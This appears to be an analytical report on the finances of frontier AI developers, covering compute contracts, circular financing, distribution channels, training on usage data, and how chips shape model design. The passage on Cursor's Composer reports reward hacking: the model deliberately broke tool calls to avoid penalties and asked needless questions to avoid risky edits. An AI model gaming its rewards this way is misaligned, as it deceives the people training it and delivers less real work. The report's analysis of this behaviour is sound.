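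The November 10 amendment shows $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion. A further $381 billion falls due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by more than 70% from the third-quarter rate to match those annual payments, before staff and other costs. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown much faster than that, so the plan looks plausible but hardly safe.

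Anthropic also held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, most of it from investors. That was nearly enough for two years of payments at the current rate. On November 19 it went public with a base offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic may have received less, because its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provided for existing shareholders to sell some of their own shares in the offering.

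### OpenAI's deals outside Microsoft

OpenAI has used a wider mix of instruments. Amazon's February 2026 investment is equity, though most of it is conditional. If OpenAI received all $50 billion and spent it only on the extra cloud services it agreed to buy from Amazon, the money would last about four of the contract's eight years.

Nvidia first proposed tying its investment in OpenAI to construction. In September 2025 the companies announced a letter of intent under which OpenAI would deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as each gigawatt came online, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. The letter wasn't a final contract, and Nvidia invested only $30 billion in OpenAI's February 2026 funding round.

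In the AMD deal, by contrast, the customer receives a stake in the supplier. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 GW of AMD's GPUs, and AMD gave it a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns this right in stages, as it deploys chips and AMD's share price reaches a series of targets. The last target is $600, at which the full warrant would be worth $96 billion. OpenAI could sell the shares to help pay for the chips. AMD's other shareholders would own a smaller but more valuable part of the company. If OpenAI bought fewer chips, it would earn fewer shares, but AMD would lose sales it had planned for.

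Oracle takes on construction risk because it has to arrange much of the capacity OpenAI will use before OpenAI pays for using it. OpenAI announced in July 2025 that the two companies would develop 4.5 GW of data centre capacity in the United States, and later put the value of the partnership at more than $300 billion over five years. That is about $60 billion a year, nearly four times OpenAI's compute cost in 2025. Powerloom's *The First Fissures* reports that banks had trouble pricing $38 billion of debt for an Oracle data centre campus, and that Oracle then announced plans to raise $50 billion by selling shares and bonds. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle's shareholders and lenders would lose money even if they had never invested in an AI developer.

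SoftBank mainly supplies capital. When OpenAI announced the Stargate data centre project in January 2025, the partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years, with SoftBank responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. SoftBank has also invested in OpenAI itself. Unlike Amazon and Nvidia, it does not sell OpenAI chips or cloud services, so it depends more than they do on OpenAI becoming valuable.

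### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier's investment comes back to it as sales. For example, a hypothetical cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends most of the money on the company's services within a year.

| Event | Cloud company's accounts | Developer's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company buys shares for $10 billion | $10 billion less cash, $10 billion of shares | $10 billion more cash, no revenue |
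| Developer buys $8 billion of computing | $8 billion of revenue, $5 billion of costs | $8 billion of costs |
| Outside customers pay the developer $3 billion | No effect | $3 billion of revenue |
| Result for the year | $3 billion profit, $7 billion less cash | $5 billion loss, $5 billion more cash |

The cloud company reports a $3 billion profit, but together the two companies lose $2 billion, because the computing costs $5 billion to provide and outsiders pay only $3 billion for what the developer does with it. If new investors then value the developer 50% higher, the cloud company may also record a $5 billion gain on its shares in the developer. If the developer fails instead, the cloud company writes off its $10 billion investment and its profit becomes a $7 billion loss.

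All of this can happen without anyone breaking an accounting rule. But $8 billion of sales looks like evidence of demand, so the cloud company may build more data centres and chipmakers may expand to supply them, even though customers have so far paid for less than half the computing.

If outside customers had instead paid $12 billion, the developer would have made a $4 billion profit and could have paid the whole cloud bill from sales. The investment would only have let it start sooner. So the best test of a circular deal is how much of the bill outside customers can cover.

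Anthropic does fairly well on this test. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was about twice its compute bill, and it made an operating profit. Google's and Amazon's 2026 share purchases, plus all the conditional funding that Zinner describes, total $50 billion, or 22% of the $231.3 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend with them. Most of the money must therefore come from customers or other investors. By comparison, Amazon's investment in OpenAI equals half of the amount added to their cloud contract.

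However, the line between insiders and outsiders is less clear than in the example. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models for their own use or to put in their products. Some of that spending probably reflects demand from their own customers, but the published figures don't separate it. Investment gains are also hard to check. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

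### Why many investors could lose at once

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have also committed more than $3 trillion, according to a late-October Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026). The count covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. It can't be added to Anthropic's $900.9 billion to find the cost of the build-out, because Google may buy chips and rent buildings to fulfil Anthropic's contract, and the sum would count some of the same computing twice.

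Annual spending is rising quickly too. The 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, listed in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), add up to as much as $740 billion. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025. Microsoft alone spent $41 billion in the quarter to June 2026, according to Nordqvist's *The AI build-out is costing hundreds of billions. Who is paying?* (2026).

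Large technology companies used to pay for most data centres from their own profits, but they increasingly rely on outside money. Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) cites at least $175 billion of credit deals for American data centres in 2025. The construction boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in. In *Data Centers* (2026), Van Nieuwerburgh argues that the newer financing structures increase borrowing and make risks harder to see, while protecting the big companies' credit ratings.

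Investors may therefore be exposed to the same risk through several investments without noticing. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, analysed an institution that holds technology shares, infrastructure funds, private loans and property debt. These investments are legally separate, but a fall in demand for AI could hurt all of them. Suppliers have a similar problem because they depend on so few customers. Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19% of the backlog at Amazon's cloud business, and OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's backlog early in 2026. *Meet Your Overlords* (Roach, 2026) reports that in November Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, named rapidly growing debt and circular financing among the possible threats to financial stability.

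Defenders of the deals reply that suppliers can rent the capacity to someone else. In June, SpaceX's lawyers told the US stock market regulator that Anthropic's capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because computing was so scarce. They were explaining why SpaceX didn't need to publish the contracts, so they had a reason to downplay its dependence on Anthropic. But the prices Anthropic paid for short-term compute that autumn support the claim that capacity was scarce.

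Resale works well if a developer fails because a competitor took its customers, since that competitor will need more chips. It works much less well if demand falls everywhere, because every supplier will be looking for tenants at once. Chips also age quickly. Chicago Booth notes that faster GPUs replace them every two or three years and that nobody yet knows what a used GPU is worth. A 20-year power contract could outlast several generations of chips.

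In the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged the risks to financial stability moderate. They added that the boom could last only if AI companies met investors' high earnings expectations, and that share prices had run far ahead of prices in debt markets.

Investors became more doubtful in the autumn. On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), linked the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and possible political limits on data centres. Chip shares lost about a quarter of their value over October and November. In late October, Musk had written that lenders had almost entirely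 stopped funding companies whose revenue came only from AI data centres. He was probably exaggerating, and SpaceX competes with some of those companies, but smaller suppliers such as Lambda do need financing to deliver what they promised.

The strongest developers could still raise money on the stock market after the November 5 fall. Anthropic completed its record offering two weeks later. Its shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by December 4 they were about 45% above it, even though the Nasdaq was slightly lower than it had been after the fall.

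## How distribution feeds back into research

Users contribute revenue, usage data and exposure to real tasks to AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI can keep paying for the compute they have ordered only if enough people use their models. Developers can also train on what people accept, reject and correct, and can find weaknesses by seeing how models perform on real jobs. One customer can provide all three, but many provide only one, depending largely on whose app, cloud or device they use.

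### Revenue that pays for compute

Only part of what customers pay to use a model can fund research. If the sale goes through a cloud marketplace, the cloud provider keeps a fee. The developer also has to pay for inference. It can spend the rest on experiments, training runs and salaries.

Figures for Anthropic give a rough idea of how much revenue is left after cloud fees and the cost of serving customers. In 2025 the company made about $2.16 billion of sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) cites a Reuters calculation that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million in fees, or 16 cents per dollar of those sales. Epoch AI's estimates imply that serving customers cost another 60 cents per dollar of revenue that year. In the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus, serving customers cost no more than about 18 cents per dollar.

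| Out of each dollar a customer pays Anthropic | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of serving the customer | 60 cents | At most 18 cents |
| Left over from a direct sale | 40 cents | At least 82 cents |
| Left over from a sale through a cloud marketplace | 24 cents | At least 66 cents |

The 2026 column assumes that the marketplaces still charged 16 cents, and both columns assume that it costs the same to serve a customer who buys through a marketplace as one who buys directly. Differences in accounting probably explain part of the fall in serving costs. Even so, the marketplace fee matters more when margins are thin. It took 40% of the margin on a direct sale in 2025, but less than 20% in 2026.

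A user brings in no money for research when serving them costs more than they pay, which is most likely with free users. OpenAI spent roughly half of its $16.3 billion compute budget on serving users in 2025. More than 800 million people were using ChatGPT each week by that October, according to *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (Tech.eu, 2025), so serving cost about $10 per weekly user for the year. The true figure for ChatGPT is lower, because OpenAI's budget also covers business customers who use its models in other ways. Serving free users uses money that could have gone to research, unless the developer can earn it back through advertising. Anthropic depends less on free users and gives no sign of planning to sell advertising, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

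Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023, its first year of sales, to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. In the first quarter of 2025, it spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue, so investors were paying for most of the research.

Customers may already have paid for more of Anthropic's work than investors have. By the end of June 2026, the company had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, so it had used about $9.5 billion of investors' money. Its revenue since 2023 was $21.3 billion, which suggests that customers covered roughly two-thirds of its spending. The estimate is rough because companies often record sales and costs before the money moves. Investors' money still mattered a great deal because it paid for the early models and led suppliers to sign very large contracts.

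A developer also has to keep improving its models to keep its revenue, and if it falls behind, it can lose some of the money it needs to catch up. Kedrosky (2026) points out in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Many people simply switch to the latest version when it comes out, so most customers would not necessarily have left without a new model. But Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to under 50% in the third, and Mowshowitz thinks this was partly because of a run of models weaker than OpenAI's.

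Large customers add to the risk. Two unnamed companies each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million. Losing either one would have cost Anthropic revenue equal to 13% of its spending on research compute that year.

### Usage data that improves training

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published some of the most detailed accounts of training on live use. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and that Cursor trains it with reinforcement learning on which suggestions people accept and reject.

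To see how this can work, suppose that the model earns 3 points when a programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 1 point when they reject it, and gets nothing if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average score from making a suggestion is:

3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

Training on these scores teaches the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of it being useful is more than 25%, because only then is the average score above zero. Programmers rate the suggestions as they work, so the company doesn't have to hire anyone to do it.

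Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its model for longer programming jobs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor releases a version of the model and collects billions of tokens from its use. Software converts users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts the model to earn more of them. Cursor then runs its standard tests to check that the new version hasn't become worse at something else, and releases it if the results are good.

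The short cycle matters because feedback is most useful when it concerns the model Cursor is currently training. After a few rounds of training, the model may no longer make the mistakes it made in older sessions. The feedback is also noisy because programmers may delete good code for unrelated reasons, so each update needs a lot of it. A small company would struggle to collect enough in five hours.

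Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

If these are relative changes, 1,000 dissatisfied messages would fall to about 969. That is a small gain, but a company that can release several updates a day might accumulate many of them. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the test or the uncertainty in the results. Given Cursor's traffic, chance is probably a smaller problem than the choice of measure. Cursor rewarded the model for responses much like the ones it then measured, so the test mainly shows that the training achieved its immediate aim. Cursor also didn't report what would have happened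 if it had spent the same compute on more training with artificial tasks.

Composer also learned to earn rewards without doing better work. At first, Cursor threw out examples in which the model used the wrong format to call a tool, such as a command that opens a file. Composer learned to make this mistake on purpose when it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the rewards.

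Even a well-designed reward measures what users do, which may differ from what is good for them. A programmer might keep code with a security flaw for months before anyone finds it. This is probably a bigger problem in medicine or law, where many users can't judge an answer themselves.

Developers often can't use the data, because contracts with businesses commonly forbid training on the customer's prompts and files. A bank, for example, doesn't want its confidential documents to influence a model that its competitors also use. Some customers object even to the developer storing their data. Mowshowitz lists data-retention problems with Fable, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, among the possible reasons for the company's slower growth. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many sales it lost as a result, but the case suggests that trying to keep more data can reduce revenue.

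An AI developer also learns less when its model runs inside someone else's product. If a programmer uses Claude through another company's editor, Anthropic receives the request and produces the code, but the editor's maker can see whether the programmer keeps, rewrites or later deletes it. That information is more valuable for training than the request and the code.

### Real tasks that show where models fail

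A developer can learn from a customer's task without training on the customer's data. Suppose an accounting firm reports that a model often mixes up currencies in long spreadsheets. The developer's engineers can make similar spreadsheets with invented numbers and add them to their tests, so researchers can check whether each proposed change helps. The developer can also generate thousands more spreadsheets for reinforcement learning.

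Having many users helps researchers choose which problems to work on. A developer with few users might spend months raising scores on a well-known test while missing a weakness that annoys customers every day. Jackson and colleagues add that real users are harder to fool than a simulation. A model that cheats in a simulated task gets a higher score, but people trying to get something done are likely to notice the cheating.

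Developers can get some of this exposure from their own staff, without a distribution partner. *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) describes Claude's early adopters as software engineers at the companies most enthusiastic about AI, above all Anthropic itself. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, many of whom presumably give Claude difficult programming and research tasks, and they can complain directly to the people who train it. But these employees won't discover much about how Claude handles a hospital's patient records or a factory's stock system.

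Much of the information from customers outside the company gets lost. Some give up on a model without explaining why. Others complain to the cloud company that sold it to them, which may not pass the complaint on. Feedback also arrives more slowly as models take on longer jobs. Most Composer users respond to an edit within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect people to check on future models only every few hours or less often. They think this feedback will be clearer because users will be judging a finished result.

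Exposure to real tasks probably helps research more than Cursor's small measured gains suggest, but the benefit is very hard to measure because developers rarely publish which improvements began with a customer's complaint.

### How the channels compare

The table shows how well each distribution channel supplies revenue, data and exposure.

| Channel | Example | Revenue | Usage data | Exposure to real tasks |
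|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | ChatGPT, Gemini | Large in total, but many users pay nothing | Plentiful, within privacy rules and users' settings | Very broad |
| Direct sale to programmers | Claude Code | High per user | Detailed, if the contract allows training | Deep in programming, limited elsewhere |
| Cloud marketplace | Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds | Large, minus a fee | Usually little | Broad, but partly second-hand |
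| Another company's product | Gemini in Siri, OpenAI's models in Copilot | Depends on the licence | Mostly stays with the partner | Depends on what the partner passes on |

OpenAI and Google have by far the largest apps. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), while ChatGPT had 100 million in 2023. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). OpenAI's lead is larger than the difference between these totals, because Google's monthly count includes people who use Gemini too rarely to appear in most weekly counts.

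Google can promote Gemini to people who already use its search engine, email and phone software, without paying a partner to reach them. It also decides what data to collect, within the law and its own privacy promises, and can report problems directly to its researchers. This gives it an advantage over developers that depend on other companies' products. But Google learns very little from someone who tries Gemini once because a button appeared in their email.

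The number of users a developer has is a poor guide to how much money it has for research. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Yet Anthropic, which develops Claude, took in $11.6 billion in one quarter of that year.

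Programming explains much of this. Claude Code reached annualised sales of $1 billion within six months of its 2025 launch and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Hobart reports that a business user at the 95th percentile of Claude Code spending costs their employer about 20 times as much per month as business users without it. This compares very heavy users with all non-users, so it doesn't show that Claude Code itself multiplies spending by 20. Hobart also notes that programmers can create further demand for AI. Someone who uses Claude to build a travel-planning app may pay once for the programming and then again each time the app calls a model to plan a trip.

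Programmers are also useful to researchers because they often know when an answer is wrong and can describe the error precisely, and because software tests can check many of their tasks automatically. But an AI developer that sells mainly to programmers may end up with a model that is much better at coding than at other work.

### Cloud marketplaces

Anthropic increasingly sells Claude through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These marketplaces produced 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The 2026 share is about $7.8 billion. If the cloud companies kept 16 cents of each dollar, they would have kept about $1.3 billion.

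In return for the fee, Anthropic gets access to the cloud providers' sales staff and existing customers. A company that already buys from Amazon can add Claude to its bill without approving a new supplier. Anthropic argued in its draft prospectus that no organisation could easily reach so much of the market alone. Many of these customers would plausibly have taken longer to buy Claude directly, or would have chosen a model their cloud provider already offered. But some would have bought directly from Anthropic anyway, and the fee on those sales is a loss.

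The cloud companies also collect customer payments for Anthropic. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of it. A dispute with either company could delay money that Anthropic needs for compute, even if customers had paid on time.

When Anthropic sells through a cloud provider, it counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the provider's fee as a marketing cost, which complicates comparisons with OpenAI. OpenAI has told its investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. For 2025, the difference would have been only $351 million, or 8% of revenue. At the pace of the second quarter of 2026, it would be around $3.5 billion a year, so OpenAI's claim is plausible for recent figures. The accounting method doesn't change how much money Anthropic can spend on research.

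OpenAI has been freer to sell its models through other cloud providers since it amended its contract with Microsoft in April 2026. Amazon's customers can now buy the models without becoming Azure customers, which should increase OpenAI's sales.

However, OpenAI may keep less of each sale than Anthropic does. If Amazon charged it the same 16% fee, and Microsoft's reported 20% revenue share applied to the full price, OpenAI would have 64 cents of each dollar left to cover serving costs and other expenses. Once its payments to Microsoft reached their cap, it would have 84 cents. The amendment could therefore help OpenAI's research budget more in later years than at first.

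### Placement in another company's products

In January 2026, Apple and Google (2026) announced that Apple would base its next generation of models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple's new models would power features including a more personal Siri. The agreement lasts several years but isn't exclusive, according to a source cited by TechBriefly (2026). Apple had also tested technology from OpenAI and Anthropic.

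The companies didn't disclose the price, but press reports estimated it at around $1 billion. Even if Apple paid Google that much every year, the payments would be small compared with the cost of frontier research.

Google will probably learn little from Siri users directly. Apple's AI features will continue to run on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, the server system Apple designed to protect users' privacy. Neither company announced that Google would receive data for training. Apple's engineers could still tell Google where the models fail, and they have a strong reason to if they want better models. But they will choose what to report and may prefer to fix some problems themselves.

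The arrangement with Apple could bring Google's technology to a vast number of people but add fairly little to Google's research. It may help Google more by denying OpenAI and Anthropic the same position, at least for now. Apple can still use other developers' models, so Google has a reason to keep Gemini ahead of those models.

OpenAI's position in Microsoft's office software has a similar weakness. Because Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share, additional Copilot sales may bring OpenAI little or no money unless Microsoft pays it another way. Microsoft also deals with Copilot's customers, so it usually hears their complaints first.

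### Wide distribution without a leading model

Apple's and Microsoft's reliance on partners suggests that having many users does not reliably lead to a frontier model. Apple already reached a huge number of people when it chose Gemini, and in a joint statement with Google it called Google's technology "the most capable foundation" for its models. Microsoft had office software and one of the largest clouds, but OpenAI still accounts for around 70% of its AI revenue.

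The Apple and Microsoft cases show that a company can have a very successful product and still lack the research team, methods or training effort to build a better model from user data. They don't isolate the effect of distribution, however, because Apple's privacy rules limit what it can learn from users, and Microsoft had less reason to build its own models while it had rights to OpenAI's.

Anthropic's history also supports this conclusion. It earned only $41 million in 2023, yet Hobart writes that the models it released the next year, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made the company hard to ignore. Anthropic could build them because its researchers were experienced and its investors were willing to pay for compute. Four of its seven founders had helped write OpenAI's 2020 paper on how models improve with scale. Distribution became important later, when Anthropic needed far more money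 than it had spent on its early models.

Cursor's choices are perhaps the best evidence of the limits of usage data. It has a great deal of data on how programmers work, but it started Composer 2.5 from Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model with publicly available weights. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that Cursor then trained the model further on a large collection of code and used reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its editor. The result ranked third on an index of coding agents from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Usage data may have helped Cursor design better training tasks, but it couldn't replace the expensive pretraining that another developer had already done.

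### Whether artificial tasks can replace user data

Some developers may not need much user data if they can make or buy enough good training tasks. A model can attempt a simulated programming task thousands of times without making a customer wait. The developer can also choose each task's difficulty and doesn't need permission to use anyone's private files. Jackson and colleagues write that such simulations are the main way companies train coding models and have worked very well.

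The person using a coding model is hard to simulate. People leave out important details, change their minds halfway through and disagree about what good code looks like. A developer can train another model to play the user, but that model will make mistakes, and the coding model may learn to suit the simulated user better than a real one. This is why Cursor added training on live use to a method that already worked.

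Artificial tasks will probably replace user data most easily in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers. User data is probably more useful for writing, teaching or customer service, where the quality of an answer depends on the reader. Even in programming, somebody has to decide which tasks to simulate, and a developer whose customers bring it real problems can make better choices. It can also use revenue from those customers to buy the tasks and the chips to train on them.

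## How partners influence the direction of research

Developers choose research projects partly based on what they can afford to run and what they can sell, and partners affect both. A partner's chips make some model designs cheaper than others, and the partner's customers may care more about better coding models than about a new way of training. Developers also influence their partners, most directly by helping to design the chips.

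### How a chip favours some model designs

An accelerator's speed depends mainly on how many calculations it can do per second, how fast it can read its memory, and how fast it can exchange data with other chips. A model that needs little calculation may still run slowly if it has to move a lot of data.

Mixture-of-experts models choose a few blocks (the experts) out of many for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 37 billion of them per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calculates that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token.

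The drawback is extra traffic between chips. The experts sit on different chips, so the system has to send each token's data to the chosen experts and bring the results back. Zhao and colleagues estimate how long this takes in one layer of the model:

time = (1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / bandwidth

Each chip handles 32 tokens at once and sends each one to nine experts. A token's data consists of about 7,000 numbers, which take up one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. If the links carry 50 gigabytes per second, the exchange takes 121 microseconds. DeepSeek alternates between two batches so that it can compute one while sending data for the other, which doubles the time per layer to 242 microseconds. With 61 layers, each new token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, so a user can receive at most about 67 tokens per second.

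The table compares that network with Nvidia's much faster GB200 system. The last column applies the same formula to a hypothetical model that uses five experts per token.

| Link speed | Limit with nine experts | Limit with five experts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 GB per second | 67 tokens per second | 122 tokens per second |
| 900 GB per second | About 1,200 tokens per second | About 2,200 tokens per second |

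On the slow network, a developer has a strong reason to use fewer experts, even if the answers get slightly worse. On the fast one, calculation or memory will probably slow the model down before the network does, so the developer can choose the number of experts mostly by quality. These network limits are theoretical, and real systems are slower.

DeepSeek had to design its V3 model around slow connections between servers. It trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links to comply with export rules. Data moved about four times as fast between chips in the same server as between servers. DeepSeek therefore divided V3's 256 specialised experts into eight groups, put each group on one server, and let each token use experts on at most four servers. This halved the worst-case traffic between servers. The limit also sometimes prevents V3 from using an expert it would otherwise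 have used, because that expert is on a fifth server. DeepSeek tested the effect on accuracy before adopting the rule.

Memory affects design in a similar way. While writing an answer, a model stores data about all earlier tokens and rereads it for each new one. DeepSeek compressed this data to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the large Llama model. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 GB instead of 52. The developers of Step-3, another Chinese model, matched this part of their model to the hardware even more deliberately. According to *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), this part does 128 operations for each byte it reads, slightly below the ratio that most of the chips they considered can sustain.

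Huawei chose the design of a 718-billion-parameter model by simulating how different versions would run on its own Ascend chips, which took less computing than training them all. The model performed about as well as DeepSeek's R1, according to Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). For another model, described in *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), engineers first narrowed the range of designs based on the memory speed and response time of a single server.

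There is direct evidence that hardware changes model design, but in these cases developers were adapting to chips they owned or could buy, not to a partner's wishes. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much less about how they design their models, so the claim that Amazon's or Microsoft's hardware has changed Claude or GPT is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because the same physical limits apply to every developer.

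### The hardware lottery

DeepSeek also developed a new number format for sending data between chips. In tests on models with around 7 billion parameters, training was more accurate with it than with standard formats of the same size. But Nvidia's chips were slow at converting numbers into and out of the format, which could add 50% to 100% overhead, so DeepSeek didn't use it.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker, who then worked at Google, used examples from early computing to argue that such lotteries can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures. Hooker also warned that specialised chips would make unusual ideas more expensive to pursue.

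Later work supports parts of this argument. *The Grand Illusion* (2023) tested functions from popular machine-learning toolkits on both GPUs and Google's TPUs. Of the functions from PyTorch, one of the most widely used toolkits, 81.4% ran more than ten times slower on the TPU. If a whole experiment slowed down that much, a one-day test would take more than ten days, and many researchers would drop the idea or wait for a GPU. But the study timed separate functions, not complete models, and some of the slowdown was probably due to the software, which has changed since 2023, rather than the chip.

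*Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) searched 1,942 model designs and found that the best design, including the share of a model's experts used for each token, depends on which hardware limit matters most. These were small models meant to run on users' devices, so the exact results may not apply to frontier models.

It is harder to tell whether the Transformer itself won a hardware lottery. It relies on large, regular calculations that GPUs do well. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that this fit with GPUs attracted more experiments, better tools and more investment, which made the Transformer look like the inevitable choice. The paper accepts that this doesn't prove any alternative was better. Gundlach and colleagues measured training in operations, not time on a particular chip, and the Transformer still did better than the LSTM, which is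 some evidence against a pure lottery. But Transformers may have received extra years of work partly because they ran well on GPUs.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that the hardware lottery can also speed up research by concentrating effort on methods that existing machines can run, but other methods may then get too little attention. The paper's example is text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it instead of writing one token after another.

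### Anthropic's work on Trainium and TPUs

Hardware also changes in response to research. According to *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026), every generation of Nvidia chips since 2017 has added a component for AI to fix a bottleneck in the previous one. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before they are widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build them. A developer with a chip-making partner can ask that partner directly for the hardware it needs.

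Anthropic has this kind of relationship with Amazon's Annapurna Labs. Amazon said in April 2026 that Anthropic provides feedback from training Claude, and that the two engineering teams talk almost every day about everything from small optimisations to the architecture of future chips. Anthropic also depends heavily on Annapurna's chips. In a statement published by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic's head of compute, James Bradbury, said that almost a million Trainium2 chips were training and serving Claude. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic wrote its own inference software for Trainium and custom code for the chip's basic calculations.

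Anthropic's influence on Trainium is therefore well documented in general terms, although Amazon's announcement doesn't name any feature that Anthropic requested. There is less evidence that Trainium has influenced Anthropic's research, but how Anthropic uses the chips gives a clue. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, report that Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 to serve customers and to generate the many attempts that reinforcement learning needs. They explain that Trainium was long a poor fit for research training because researchers constantly try new model designs and need software that supports many operations. A finished model changes much less, so engineers can spend weeks making it run fast.

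A researcher at Anthropic with an unusual idea may therefore have had to test it on other chips, and to wait if those were busy, while a colleague working on reinforcement learning could use Trainium. This could have shifted Anthropic's research towards reinforcement learning, but that is speculation, and Anthropic had good reasons to invest in it anyway. Any such effect should be weakening, because Amazon now lets researchers use PyTorch on Trainium much as they would on a GPU, though Chen and Patel found the software still far less mature than Nvidia's.

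Schultz's article for Amazon, *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies*, reports that Trainium3 delivers up to 40% more performance per dollar than Trainium2. Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 and TPUs matched or beat Nvidia's GB300 on the cost of generating tokens, which they attribute partly to Amazon's cheap supply chain and partly to the chip's design. The FTC found that a participant in at least one partnership had estimated a price-performance gain from joint design, but the published report gives no figure. None of these sources separates a developer's contribution from what the chip designers would have achieved without it.

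Anthropic's influence on TPUs is harder to trace. Google says Anthropic placed its large orders because of the chips' price and efficiency, but that doesn't show whether Anthropic helped design them. Google builds Gemini on TPUs, so it presumably designs them with Gemini's needs in mind. Anthropic might then find that models designed like Gemini are the cheapest to run on TPUs, even if Google never asks it to change anything.

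### OpenAI's chip with Broadcom

Sam Altman said that OpenAI and Microsoft had refined and tested the Maia chip together. OpenAI has had more control over its newer chip, Jalapeño, which it unveiled with Broadcom in June 2026. OpenAI did the core design, while Broadcom contributed expertise in connectivity and other areas, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). OpenAI says that its own models helped with the chip's development, which took nine months.

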